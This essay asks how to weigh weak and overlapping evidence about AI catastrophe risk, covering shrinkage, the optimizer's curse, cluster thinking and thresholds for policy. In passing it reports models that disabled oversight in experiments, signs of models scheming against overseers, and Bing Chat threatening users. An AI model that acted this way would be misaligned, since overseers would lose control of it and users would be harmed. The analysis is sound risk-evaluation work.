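The comparison of two shares in the replies to *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* shows why people who weigh all the evidence do not automatically prefer the better-studied option. If the safe share is equally likely to return anything from 1% to 2%, and the uncertain one anything from 0% to 10%, their average returns are 1.5% and 5%. The uncertain share would be no better than the safe one only if most of the probability were on returns near zero, for instance with an 85% chance of no return and a 15% chance of 10%.

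Some donors think, all things considered, that work on AI risk does more good than global health programmes. One commenter said that if these donors chose global health anyway because the AI work lacked high-quality studies, they would be choosing it for "style points".

### Many weak arguments or one strong one

If weak evidence counts, many pieces of it can make a case. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended building a case this way in 2013. Sinick had been trying to decide whether reducing AI risk was a good use of charitable money by looking for one relatively strong argument for or against it, but the answer kept changing as new evidence came in. Sinick noticed that some people whose views on such questions held up better relied on many independent weak arguments.

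Sinick's main example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a person's earnings. Graduates in engineering and computer science earn more, though they may have been more able to begin with. Their degrees may show employers that they are intelligent, though the harder courses may also lower their grades. Conventional wisdom supports the claim too, but it is often wrong. Sinick gave six such arguments and supposed that each had a 50% chance of being outweighed by its counterarguments. If these chances were independent, the probability that all six were outweighed would be only about 1.5%. Some of the counterarguments overlapped, so Sinick was only about 90% confident in the claim.

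The 1.5% is the chance that none of the arguments survives, not the chance that the claim is false, because an argument can survive its critics and still be weak. The final probability of the claim also depends heavily on the prior. Six independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 64, which raises a prior of 50% to about 98% but a prior of 1% to only about 39%. It is therefore much easier to make a convincing case this way for an ordinary claim about salaries than for an unprecedented catastrophe.

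Critics replied that someone who wants to reach a conclusion can easily invent several weak arguments for it, but not a proof. People also hear more arguments from their own side. A person surrounded by supporters of one party will hear dozens of weak arguments for its policies and few against, so they might judge better by comparing the best argument on each side. A participant in *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, an online discussion prompted by AI risk, had likewise concluded that one strong argument outweighs many weak ones.

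Sinick accepted that these weaknesses were real and recommended using both approaches. The advice was to list the weak arguments on both sides and, when the stakes are high, to ask opponents to supply some. Sinick also suggested writing down four to eight things that should be observable if the claim is true, and then checking them. This makes it harder to invent support for the claim, because the predictions can fail.

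### Five items or one item five times

How much weak pieces of evidence add up to depends on whether they are independent. For example, a probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply those odds by 32, giving 32 to 99, or a probability of about 24%. If four of the pieces just repeat the source of the fifth, the combined ratio is only 2, and the odds rise to 2 to 99, or about 2%.

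Independence has a precise meaning here. Five items that all support a true claim will tend to turn up together because the claim is true, and that is no problem. They are independent if, once a person knows whether the claim is true, learning one item would not change how much they expect the others. Where this fails, the ratio for each new item has to take the earlier ones into account:

combined ratio = ratio of item 1 × ratio of item 2 given item 1 × ratio of item 3 given items 1 and 2, and so on

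Partial copying weakens evidence more than most people would expect. Suppose an item appears 40% of the time if a claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2. Each later item has a 50% chance of repeating the original and otherwise arises independently. Once the original has appeared, a later item appears 70% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false, a ratio of only about 1.17.

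| How the five items are related | Combined ratio | Belief after starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 32 | about 24% |
| Each of the other four has a 50% chance of repeating the original | about 3.7 | about 3.6% |
| The other four all repeat the original | 2 | about 2% |

Sinick gave an example of how this can deceive an investor. A sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like it, the project looks sound, and impressive people are joining. A bubble could explain all four observations, so they may not be independent reasons to invest. A commenter on *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* recommended breaking arguments down into the evidence behind them and removing any overlap before updating.

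### Shared sources in the debate about AI

Much of the evidence about AI risk overlaps. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* notes that many predictions of rapid progress, including *AI 2027*, draw on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Suppose someone sees METR's chart, reads *AI 2027*, watches the video that 80,000 Hours made about it, and then finds a survey in which researchers expect rapid progress. The scenario draws on the chart, the video retells the scenario, and some of the researchers may have seen all three, so together they should count for less than four independent pieces of evidence. If METR's tasks turned out to be a poor guide to other work, all four would lose some of their force.

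Forecasts and surveys can also influence each other. If a forecaster moves towards a survey's average and the next survey's respondents read the forecast, the forecast and the new survey then seem to confirm each other. Agreement between people who share assumptions and sources is still evidence, but it is much weaker than agreement between the same number of people who formed their views independently.

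Reassuring evidence has the same problem. The billion people who use conversational AI every week without disaster mostly use a few models for low-stakes tasks, so their experiences are far from a billion independent tests of what a more capable agent would do.

Pieces of evidence may also support different steps of the argument. If each of Hadshar's four steps has a 50% chance, even conclusive evidence for the capability step raises the probability of all four only to 12.5%. Readers of a list of weak arguments can't see this limit unless its author says which step each argument supports.

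Some pieces of evidence depend less on each other. The theorem about power-seeking in optimal agents, the experiments in which models disabled oversight and the Hugging Face incident arose in different ways, so a flaw in the theorem would not change what happened at Hugging Face. Three items like these can together be stronger evidence than a dozen essays that share a premise.

### Evidence that reaches people through a filter

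Even independent studies can mislead if someone has selected them. Suppose again that a study gives an alarming result 40% of the time if a claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A reader who picks a study at random and finds it alarming has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.

Now suppose the reader relies on a newsletter whose editor looks through several studies for one alarming result to print. With five studies to choose from, the editor will find one 92% of the time if the claim is true and 67% of the time if it is false, so the ratio falls to about 1.4. With twenty studies, the figures rise to nearly 100% and about 99%, and the ratio falls to about 1.01. Even if the printed study is excellent, the reader would almost certainly have seen one like it whether or not the claim was true. A company that runs twenty tests and publishes only one that its model passed gives its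 customers just as little information.

In an example from Pettigrew, true evidence leads a person to lose a bet every time. The numbers 1 to 4 are arranged in a ring, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The person always learns, truthfully, that the answer is either the right number or one of its two neighbours. If the right number is 2, they learn that it is 1, 2 or 3. Two of these are odd, so they bet that the right number is odd and lose. The same thing happens with every other number. The person has updated on what they learned but ignored how that information was chosen. Someone who knew the rule could work out the right number, because it is always the middle one of the three.

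A reader who knows how a filter works can recover information in the same way. Suppose the editor prints every alarming result from the twenty studies, and four appear. Those four alone give a ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 in favour of the claim. But the reader can infer that the other sixteen studies found nothing alarming, each with a ratio of 60% ÷ 80% = 0.75. All twenty together have a ratio of about 0.16, so the full record counts against the claim by about six to one.

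Readers of the AI debate rarely know how many studies, incidents or arguments somebody left out. One commenter on *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* noted that people drawn to effective altruism by stories of doom then give their attention to more such stories. AI companies, meanwhile, prefer to publicise good news. Reading both sides helps, but it does not reveal results that neither side reported.

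### When missing evidence counts

If finding something would raise a belief, then looking for it and failing to find it must lower the belief. The size of the drop depends on how likely the search was to find it if it was there. Suppose a test detects a dangerous behaviour 80% of the time when a model has it and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it does not. A clean result is then about 0.21 times as likely from a model with the behaviour as from one without it (20% ÷ 95%), and it reduces a 10% belief that the model has the behaviour to about 2%. If the test would detect the behaviour only 10% of the time, the ratio is about 0.95 and the belief barely changes.

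On the view that Hadshar found plausible, the lack of public examples of misaligned power-seeking in 2023 was relatively weak evidence against the risk. The same lack would be stronger evidence if systems were more capable and tests were better.

Silence is also evidence when someone would probably have spoken. One of Sinick's six arguments was that clever friends who enjoyed attacking conventional wisdom had never attacked the belief about quantitative degrees. This is weak evidence because they could have discussed only a few of the many beliefs open to attack.

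A company's silence about its own tests can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a company publishes its safety results 90% of the time when a model passes and 10% of the time when it fails. It then releases a model without publishing any results. The silence is nine times as likely if the model failed as if it passed, so a customer who had put the chance of failure at 10% should raise it to 50%.

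## Counting weak evidence but limiting its influence

People who hold this view count weak evidence but do not take estimates based on it literally. Suppose someone multiplies a string of guesses and concludes that a project to reduce AI risk will save a million lives. The guesses contain some information, so the estimate should have some influence. But its error is probably very large, so the person should move it towards what they would have expected before doing the calculation, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

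### Why an unbiased estimate still needs adjusting

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was answering donors who ranked charities with explicit formulas. They admitted that their estimates were rough, but thought they could use an estimate unadjusted if it was as likely to be too low as too high. Some concluded that the best charities must be those working to prevent human extinction, because the stakes were so large that any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

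In one of Karnofsky's counterexamples, a person can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but also makes a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. Someone who took both estimates literally would let the child drown.

An estimate is unbiased if, for any given true value, its errors average out to zero. But donors know the estimate and have to infer the true value. Because ordinary charities are much more common than outstanding ones, a very high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose organisation Giving What We Can was among those Karnofsky criticised, agreed with this part and compared it to IQ tests. If someone scores 150 on one test and the average is 100, the best guess for their next score is somewhere between the two.

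Review sites have the same problem. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate treated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with a single five-star review then scored 3.78, and one with a hundred such reviews scored 4.88. By the same method, a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars would get 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would get 4.70.

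### How large the discount is

Estimates of a charity's impact do not come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out a more general adjustment. Amodei assumed that the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the prior is centred on zero, the result is:

adjusted estimate = estimate × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

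Here s and e are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors, so about two-thirds of cases lie within one s, or one e, of the average. If the prior is centred on another number, the same factor applies to the distance between the estimate and that number.

In February 2026 the blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, applied this formula to imaginary charities whose true effects had a spread of 100 lives saved per million dollars. With an error of 50, the factor is 10,000 ÷ 12,500, or 0.80, and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. With an error of 500, the factor is only about 0.04, and the same estimate becomes about 10. The spread of plausible true values falls from 100 to about 45 when the error is 50, but only to about 98 when it is 500.

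In the debate under *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a commenter suggested that if one cause is ten times more certain than another, people should downweight the less certain one 100-fold. In the example above, however, ten times the error reduces the factor from 0.80 to 0.038, a discount of about 21-fold. The discount for any tenfold increase in error is (s² + 100e²) ÷ (s² + e²), so it depends on how large the error was to begin with.

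| Smaller error | Larger error | Factors (s = 100) | Extra discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.99 and 0.50 | about 2-fold |
| 50 | 500 | 0.80 and 0.038 | about 21-fold |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.20 and 0.0025 | about 80-fold |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.038 and 0.0004 | about 96-fold |

The rule is therefore roughly right only when both errors are large compared with the spread of true values, and titotal offers it only as an approximation for large errors.

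The other commenter in the forum debate thought that many supporters of work on AI risk neglect shrinkage. But even after a heavy discount, either option could be better. With s at 100, an estimate of 1,000 lives for a speculative project, with an error of 500, shrinks to about 38. An estimate of 40 for a well-studied project, with an error of 50, shrinks to 32. If the speculative estimate were 800, the well-studied project would be slightly better.

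The discount also depends on s. If speculative projects vary more in their true effects, their estimates deserve more trust than this example suggests. If the true effects of such projects had a spread (s) of 1,000, a project with an error of 500 would get the same factor of 0.80 as the well-studied one. A supporter of work on AI risk can therefore accept the formula and argue that the best projects in the field are far better than average.

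Many people use a cruder method and multiply an estimate they distrust by 10% or 1%. Karnofsky objected that a flat discount ignores how far the estimate is from the prior and how weak the evidence for it is. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a benefit of X with an error that is also X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which is about 0.1 if X is 10 but only 0.001 if X is 1,000. The larger claim counts for less because its error is also larger. Karnofsky used this result against Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands money by threatening an enormous harm.

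Ord replied that the bell curve is the wrong distribution for such cases. If extreme true values are more common than a bell curve implies, a high estimate deserves a smaller discount. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, answered that the exact shape matters little when an estimate is very vague. An estimate that fits almost any true value about equally well hardly changes the prior, whatever the shape of either distribution.

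### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky doubted that people could usually make this adjustment with a formula, because they would have to put numbers on both the prior and the error. Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) describes a less formal way to limit the influence of weak evidence. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts the conclusion that follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one favours, and weighs the perspectives against each other. The less robust a perspective is, the less weight it can be given. Karnofsky uses "robustness" to mean roughly the chance that a conclusion would survive more information and a better model.

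Karnofsky gives the example of choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar. For the vaccination charity, they halve the figure because the evidence may be overstated, and halve it again because the organisation may be less competent than it seems. For the space charity, they cut the figure by 95% because the calculations are speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer the other charity, and by 95% because charities of the other kind have a better record. These cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original figure. The space charity still comes out ahead because so many people might live in space that its original figure is more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's.

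A cluster thinker considers the same facts. The estimated value of vaccination is high and fairly reliable. The estimate for space is even higher, but it is so uncertain that the cluster thinker gives it little weight. The quality of the organisation, expert opinion and the record of similar charities all favour vaccination, and the cluster thinker is reasonably confident about each of these, so they choose the vaccination charity. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

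One reason for this limit is that a single bad guess can badly distort an estimate built from a long chain of them. The economist Robin Hanson justified signing up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival, with ten propositions that he thought were each 50% to 80% likely. Multiplied together, these give a probability between 0.1% and 11%. If the true probability of one proposition is 1 in 100,000, the result is at least 50,000 times too high. Hadshar's four-step argument for AI catastrophe has the same structure, so it would give too high a probability if it left out a necessary fifth step. However, someone who considers only that argument may overlook other routes to catastrophe, which would make their estimate too low.

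Karnofsky also compares cluster thinking to successful forecasting systems, which combine several models. If one component of such a system produced an answer 10 billion times larger than the others, its designers would suspect a coding error. Another comparison is with a drunk person who has thought of a reason to jump from a height. The person could give the argument less weight because they are drunk, but they would have to decide how much less while drunk, so a fixed limit on what such an argument can justify is safer.

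Karnofsky's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* gives a more formal version of the idea. A person expects to make $50 on average from a fair coin toss that pays $100 for heads. They expect the same from an investment that pays $100 if a business they know little about goes public, because they guess that the chance is 50%. But they have a poor record as an investor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this record suggests opportunities that look this good lose $10 on average, with an uncertainty of $20. Karnofsky averages the estimate from the record with the estimate from each calculation, weighting each estimate by one divided by the square of its uncertainty. If the coin calculation has an uncertainty of $1, the record hardly matters and the toss is still worth about $50. If the business calculation has an uncertainty of $60, the investment is worth about minus $4.

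This method assumes that the models' errors are independent. It can also give strange results when models with small margins of error disagree. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, imagined one model that values an action at 1,000, give or take 10, and another that values it at 10,000, give or take 100. The method combines these into a value of about 1,089, which is practically impossible under either model. Karnofsky defended this answer because the first model is much more precise. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, thought the sensible conclusion was that one of the models was badly wrong.

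The AI debate has a similar split, with some people nearly certain of catastrophe and others nearly certain it won't happen. A number between the two may fit neither side's view of the world. Beckstead's alternative was to average the models' answers, weighting each by the probability that its model is correct. With equal probabilities, the action would be worth 5,500. That figure also lies between the two models' answers, but it is an average over two possibilities and does not imply that the true value is close to it.

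Karnofsky recommended sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final decision, and thought that the world as a whole needed more sequence thinking. In GiveWell's account, sequence thinking is better for generating new ideas, and it is easier to criticise because each assumption is visible. Karnofsky had initially resisted some arguments about global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, but later found that people had investigated them more thoroughly than it had first seemed.

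### Whether a cap ignores the stakes

Commenting on Karnofsky's post, Robert Wiblin imagined a cluster thinker who believes that the solar system is all that exists. A charity that promotes space colonisation gets the highest possible score for potential impact but loses to another charity on other grounds. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. Because that score was already at its maximum, the other charity still wins. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers would make fewer mistakes overall, but that their mistakes would be concentrated in the cases with the highest stakes, so their typical results might improve while their average results got worse.

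Beckstead gave a more ordinary example. Someone can imagine how an action could cause a nuclear meltdown, while the opposing considerations are much more certain but concern only manners or company policy. Beckstead thought a good decision procedure should allow the possible meltdown to outweigh them. He also worried that cluster thinkers might favour an excellent opera charity over an average vaccination charity because the opera charity would score better on transparency, staff and room for more funding.

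Karnofsky replied that certainty limits how much weight an argument can have, but does not determine its weight. An extremely uncertain argument can matter only a little, while a moderately certain one can matter a lot if it concerns something very important. This view answers the opera example, since nobody doubts that saving children matters more than staging operas. It also allows a moderately certain warning of a meltdown to outweigh many concerns about manners.

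For AI, the reply moves the argument to whether the case for catastrophic risk is extremely uncertain or moderately certain. People can largely ignore the case if they find it extremely uncertain, but may have to act on it if they find it moderately certain. Karnofsky gives no measurement that would decide between the two. In the 2014 papers, Karnofsky did call reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause for donors, and wrote that people could justify giving to a project with a small chance of success if they had studied the issue and the people involved closely enough to reduce their uncertainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, asked Karnofsky to add that it considered that risk highly probable.

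Cluster thinking also makes it easier to rationalise. Beckstead noted that someone with ten arguments for a view can lose one and fall back on the other nine without checking whether they share its weakness. A sequence thinker can hide a bias in a guess about a single number, but critics can at least find that number and dispute it.

### The optimizer's curse

Picking the highest of several estimates creates a further problem, which James Smith and Robert Winkler described in *Management Science* in 2006 and called the optimizer's curse. The option at the top of a list is probably there partly because someone overestimated it. An executive who always chooses the project with the highest estimate will therefore be disappointed on average, even if no individual estimate is biased. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, since the winner is often the person who overvalued the item most.

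Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a calculation for options whose true value is zero. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of three options will appear to be worth about 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of thirty about 2. A developer who tests thirty safety techniques for an AI system and adopts the highest scorer should expect it to do worse in use than its score suggests, unless the tests are very precise.

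titotal's February models show how this affects decisions. In the first, an evaluator compares 30 charities whose true effects have a spread of 100 lives and whose estimates have an error of 50. Over 10,000 simulations, the evaluator typically overestimated the top charity by about 50 lives, or around 25%. Picking the charity with the highest estimate was still the best strategy, and it found the truly best charity slightly more than half the time. When every estimate has the same error and the same prior, shrinkage lowers the numbers but does not change their order.

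In the second model, 15 of the charities were speculative, and their estimates had an error of 200. On average, they were as effective as the other 15. An evaluator who picked the charity with the highest estimate chose a speculative one 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative charities and picking the one with the highest estimate from the rest saved nearly twice as many lives.

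titotal then multiplied the well-grounded estimates by 0.80 and the speculative ones by 0.20, as the shrinkage formula requires. The evaluator now chose a well-grounded charity 90% of the time, made the right choice between the two groups about 75% of the time and saved more lives than with any of the other strategies. Once someone has shrunk every estimate correctly, picking the highest no longer leads to disappointment on average.

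This result depends on the assumption that true effects have the same spread in both groups, and titotal warns that different values would give different results. But the model shows that errors can affect a donor's choice even when they are symmetrical, since such errors led the evaluator to the wrong charity most of the time.

### The claim that top risk estimates are 50,000 times too high

In June 2026 titotal applied the same reasoning to existential risks and concluded that a researcher who ranks 100 possible threats to humanity would typically overestimate the top one by a factor of more than 50,000. The researcher might give it about a 1% chance of wiping out humanity when the true chance was closer to one in a million.

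The model has two main assumptions. The first is that the true probabilities follow a power law, in which most threats are very improbable and a few are much more likely. The minimum probability is one in 10 million, and each time the probability rises tenfold, only a tenth as many threats exceed it. titotal chose this pattern because earthquakes, wars, terrorist attacks and many other dangers roughly follow it. The second assumption is that researchers make enormous errors, with estimates falling within a factor of 100 of the truth only about 68% of the time. titotal based this figure on how widely experts disagree.

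The overestimate depends heavily on the inputs. With 10 threats instead of 100, it falls to about 1,000-fold, and with 1,000 threats it rises to about a million-fold. Each tenfold reduction in the typical error cuts it by a factor of roughly 100. titotal could make the overestimate disappear by combining several favourable assumptions, including a strong tendency to underestimate every threat. Opposite assumptions raised it to a trillion-fold.

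titotal also compared 50 well-understood threats with 50 speculative ones. Estimates of the speculative threats typically had errors of 100-fold, and estimates of the others had errors of tenfold. The top speculative threat usually looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but the well-understood threat was really about four times as dangerous. For comparison, Ord's book *The Precipice* put the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal did not conclude that nuclear war was the greater risk, since that depends on how certain each estimate is.

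One reader replied that the model excludes large risks from the start and has no way to update on evidence. On the first point, the power law gives only about one threat in 100,000 a true probability of 1% or more, so a list of 100 threats has about a 0.1% chance of containing even one. Anyone who accepts this prior already believes, before ranking any threats, that the risk of extinction from AI is extremely unlikely to be as high as 1%.

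The same prior can be applied to a single estimate, which shows how much of the result comes from the two assumptions.

| Typical error in the estimate | What an estimate of 1% becomes | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of about 3 | about 0.3% | about 4-fold |
| A factor of 10 | about 0.005% | about 200-fold |
| A factor of 100 | about 0.00003% | about 30,000-fold |

Anyone who accepted the prior would have to make the same corrections, even if they had never ranked any threats. The dispute is therefore mainly about the prior and the size of the errors. titotal acknowledged that the power law was the most doubtful part of the model. The evidence for it comes from comparing small and large events of one type, such as earthquakes, rather than different threats to humanity. Nobody can check directly whether the power law holds for those threats, because human extinction has never happened.

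The reader's second point was about evidence that has arrived since people first became worried about AI, including AI systems' growing ability to assist with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and signs of models scheming against their overseers. Such evidence should move even a very low prior. But raising a prior of one in a million to 1% would take 13 or 14 independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, or a few items with much larger ratios. A high probability of catastrophe is therefore compatible with the power law, but only given a lot of evidence specific to AI.

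The two also disagreed about whether widespread concern counts as such evidence. The reader argued that several people had identified the risk independently, often before anyone ranked threats, and that researchers from different intellectual backgrounds had since reached similar conclusions. titotal thought early overestimates had spread through a closely connected community. If so, agreement among its members adds little evidence.

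titotal did not want people to ignore these threats. A nuclear bomb in one city would be terrible even if it did not end humanity, and people can prepare for a danger without knowing its exact probability. The reader who criticised the model added that when a threat looks serious but the estimate is very uncertain, research into it may be especially valuable, because a better estimate could change what many people do.

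### Whether anyone can carry out the correction

In 2019 Christian Smith, who had been the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, argued in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that the proposed correction is usually unworkable. It suits an organisation that has many past estimates and accurate measurements of how those projects turned out. Donors rarely have such data, and nobody has had a chance to collect any for new causes. Smith calls the correction a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something people do not have.

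Karnofsky responded to the lack of data by relying on intuition. He argued that the brain draws on many reference classes, and that someone who wrote down only what they could name and justify might end up with a worse prior than their gut feeling would give them. Christian Smith agreed that intuitions deserve attention but denied that this is a Bayesian method. In his view, a person who really had a prior could draw it and do the calculation, and calling ordinary good judgement a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more exact than it is.

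Some supporters of shrinkage share part of this doubt. Amodei, who derived the formula, commented that its purpose was to show that literal estimates mislead, and that using it for precise calculations was much harder. titotal lists several obstacles: evaluators never observe the true effects or the errors separately, the errors may be correlated, and extra scrutiny of the leading options may already have removed some of the overestimate. A bad correction could make the estimates worse.

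GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse, but it does discount some weak evidence. Its estimate for deworming programmes relied heavily on large income gains found in follow-ups to a single experiment, and GiveWell multiplied the effect by 0.13. titotal wondered how much larger the discount should be for a cause with no trials. A later GiveWell post suggested a simpler approach, in which donors set a minimum for estimated benefits and, among the projects that meet it, favour those with the most robust evidence.

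Christian Smith's objection is a strong one against any precise discount for AI risk. It is a weaker reason to leave estimates unadjusted, because doing so sets the discount factor at 1, which is right only if the error is negligible compared with the spread of true values. Smith did not recommend this either, and suggested comparing several different models and funding work with observable results, so that people learn where their models fail.

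### Which prior suits AI risk

BeerAdvocate could calculate the average rating of all its beers, but it still had to decide how many reviews with that rating to add to each beer. Karnofsky recalled that when the site reduced that number, lesser-known beers overtook many of the popular ones. For a deworming charity, even the right average is unclear, because it could be the average for deworming charities, health charities or charities in general.

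Choosing a starting probability is even harder for AI. Someone who compares AI with other new technologies, or with past predictions of human extinction, will start with a very low probability, while someone who compares it with cases in which a more capable species displaced a less capable one will start much higher. Each comparison is relevant, and the shrinkage formula doesn't determine which one to use.

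The next table shows how much the choice matters. It applies the formula on a logarithmic scale (powers of ten) and assumes that the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain, each by about a factor of 10, so the adjusted figure is halfway between them on that scale.

| Prior centred on | An estimate of 10% becomes | An estimate of 0.1% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
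| 10% | 10% | 1% |

Shrinkage raises estimates that are below the average as well as lowering those above it, as Ord pointed out in reply to Karnofsky. Someone whose prior is 10% should therefore raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The optimizer's curse also has a counterpart at the bottom of a ranking, where the threats that look least dangerous probably rank there partly because someone underestimated them. titotal accepted this but thought those threats were still very unlikely to cause extinction.

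Karnofsky did not intend people to apply the correction directly to probabilities. The 2014 papers apply it to estimates of how much good an action would do, and reject the idea that an uncertain probability must be low. A number straight out of a model is evidence about the risk, so it makes sense to combine it with a prior. But an expert who says 10% may already have considered the model, the reasons to doubt it and the record of similar warnings, and shrinking that figure again with the same prior would count the same doubts twice. titotal accepted that some people may have lowered a first guess of 20% to 5% out of modesty, but doubted that they would have lowered it by the right amount.

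The prior matters less as independent estimates accumulate. Suppose one person starts at 0.001% and another at 10%, which is 10,000 times higher. Both then see two estimates, one of 10% and one of 0.1%, each as uncertain as their own priors. The first person moves to 0.1% and the second to about 2%, which is only about 20 times higher. After ten such estimates averaging 1% on a log scale, they would be at about 0.5% and 1.2%. The estimates reduce the prior's influence this much only if their errors are independent, and people who estimate AI risk often read each other's work.

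## Matching the standard of evidence to the action

People who hold the fourth position think nobody can say whether the evidence for an AI catastrophe is "enough" without specifying a policy, its drawbacks and how much it would help. Similarly, a doctor will order a blood test on a vague suspicion but wants a firm diagnosis before amputating a leg. This makes some of the dispute between the other positions unnecessary, because a person can consistently demand strong evidence for one policy and very little for another.

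### A rule for when to act

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A measure costs C and would prevent a share s of the loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − s) × L, plus the cost C, which people pay whether or not a catastrophe was coming. The measure is worth taking if it lowers the total, which happens when:

p × s × L > C

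Dividing both sides by s × L gives the lowest probability at which the measure pays for itself:

p > C ÷ (s × L)

The table applies this to two invented measures against a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion.

| | Reporting rule | Restriction on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Share of the loss it prevents | 1% | 50% |
| Loss prevented if the catastrophe was coming | $10 billion | $500 billion |
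| Lowest probability that justifies it | 0.1% | 20% |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% should support the reporting rule, which has an expected benefit of $500 million, and oppose the restriction, which would cost $100 billion and save $25 billion on average. Two people who put the risk at 0.15% and 15% should also support the rule and oppose the restriction, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

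The rule also shows how much evidence each measure needs. A person who starts at 0.01% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 10 to reach 0.1%, but about 2,500 to reach 20%. Five independent items with a ratio of 2 each would raise their estimate to about 0.3%, which is enough to justify the reporting rule but far below the threshold for the restriction.

A low cost alone doesn't justify a measure, because there must also be evidence for s, the share of the loss it would prevent. If the reporting rule prevented only 0.001% of the loss, it would save at most $10 million and would not be worth its cost even if the catastrophe were certain. Lofgren raised this kind of objection to SB 1047, complaining that it relied on tests nobody had written.

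A reporting rule can also be valuable without preventing any harm itself, because what officials learn may change a later decision. Suppose they put the risk at 10%, which is too low to justify the restriction. If they learned that the catastrophe was certain, they would impose the restriction, for a net gain of $400 billion. A reporting rule with only a 1% chance of revealing the truth in time would then be worth 1% × 10% × $400 billion, or $400 million, which is 40 times its cost. This extends Good's argument for free evidence to evidence that has a small cost.

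The calculation treats a dollar of cost the same whoever pays it. Those who agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that coercion needs special justification can require the benefit to be several times the cost. That raises the probability needed to justify each measure, but the restriction still requires far more evidence than the reporting rule.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" about when to act. According to the 2025 edition, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes on this point, early measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if action is delayed, a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

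In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the drawback of early action differently, as the danger of entrenching interventions that do not work. That can be worse than wasted effort, since an entrenched rule may keep out a better one. The edition makes no specific policy recommendations.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* nevertheless treats the 2025 passage as an excuse for policy without proof. The post objects to emotive phrases such as "impending risk" in a text that admits the evidence is limited, and calls it alarming that a high-profile expert panel should write this way. The complaint about tone is partly fair, because a reader could conclude that the danger is certain and only formal confirmation is missing. But the passage also warns against unnecessary measures, which an argument for acting regardless of the evidence would be unlikely to include.

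A better criticism is that the passage treats early action and waiting as single options. The $10 million reporting rule hardly poses a dilemma, because a mistake in either direction is cheap to correct. The choice is much harder for the $100 billion restriction, since imposing it unnecessarily would waste that money and wrongly waiting could cost five times as much.

Some AI companies have already acted on evidence that fell well short of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that several released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, without first establishing that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. The possibility was enough reason to add safeguards, though it would have been a weak reason to abandon the model.

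### Why the available evidence may be a biased sample

A regulator who waits for more evidence relies on somebody to produce it. Casper and colleagues, three computer scientists, argue that the people best placed to produce it often have little reason to, and that the published evidence therefore leaves out certain harms.

Their first example is Bing Chat, an AI assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023. It sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers could not learn from the technical and management decisions involved. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* makes the more general complaint that AI companies carry out a large fraction of safety research and have become increasingly opaque about the results.

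Other harms go unrecorded because they are hard to measure. A developer can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group of people, and can train it not to. Subtler prejudice in the words a model associates with that group often remains after the training. Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found that many benchmarks meant to show that models are harmless mainly tracked general ability.

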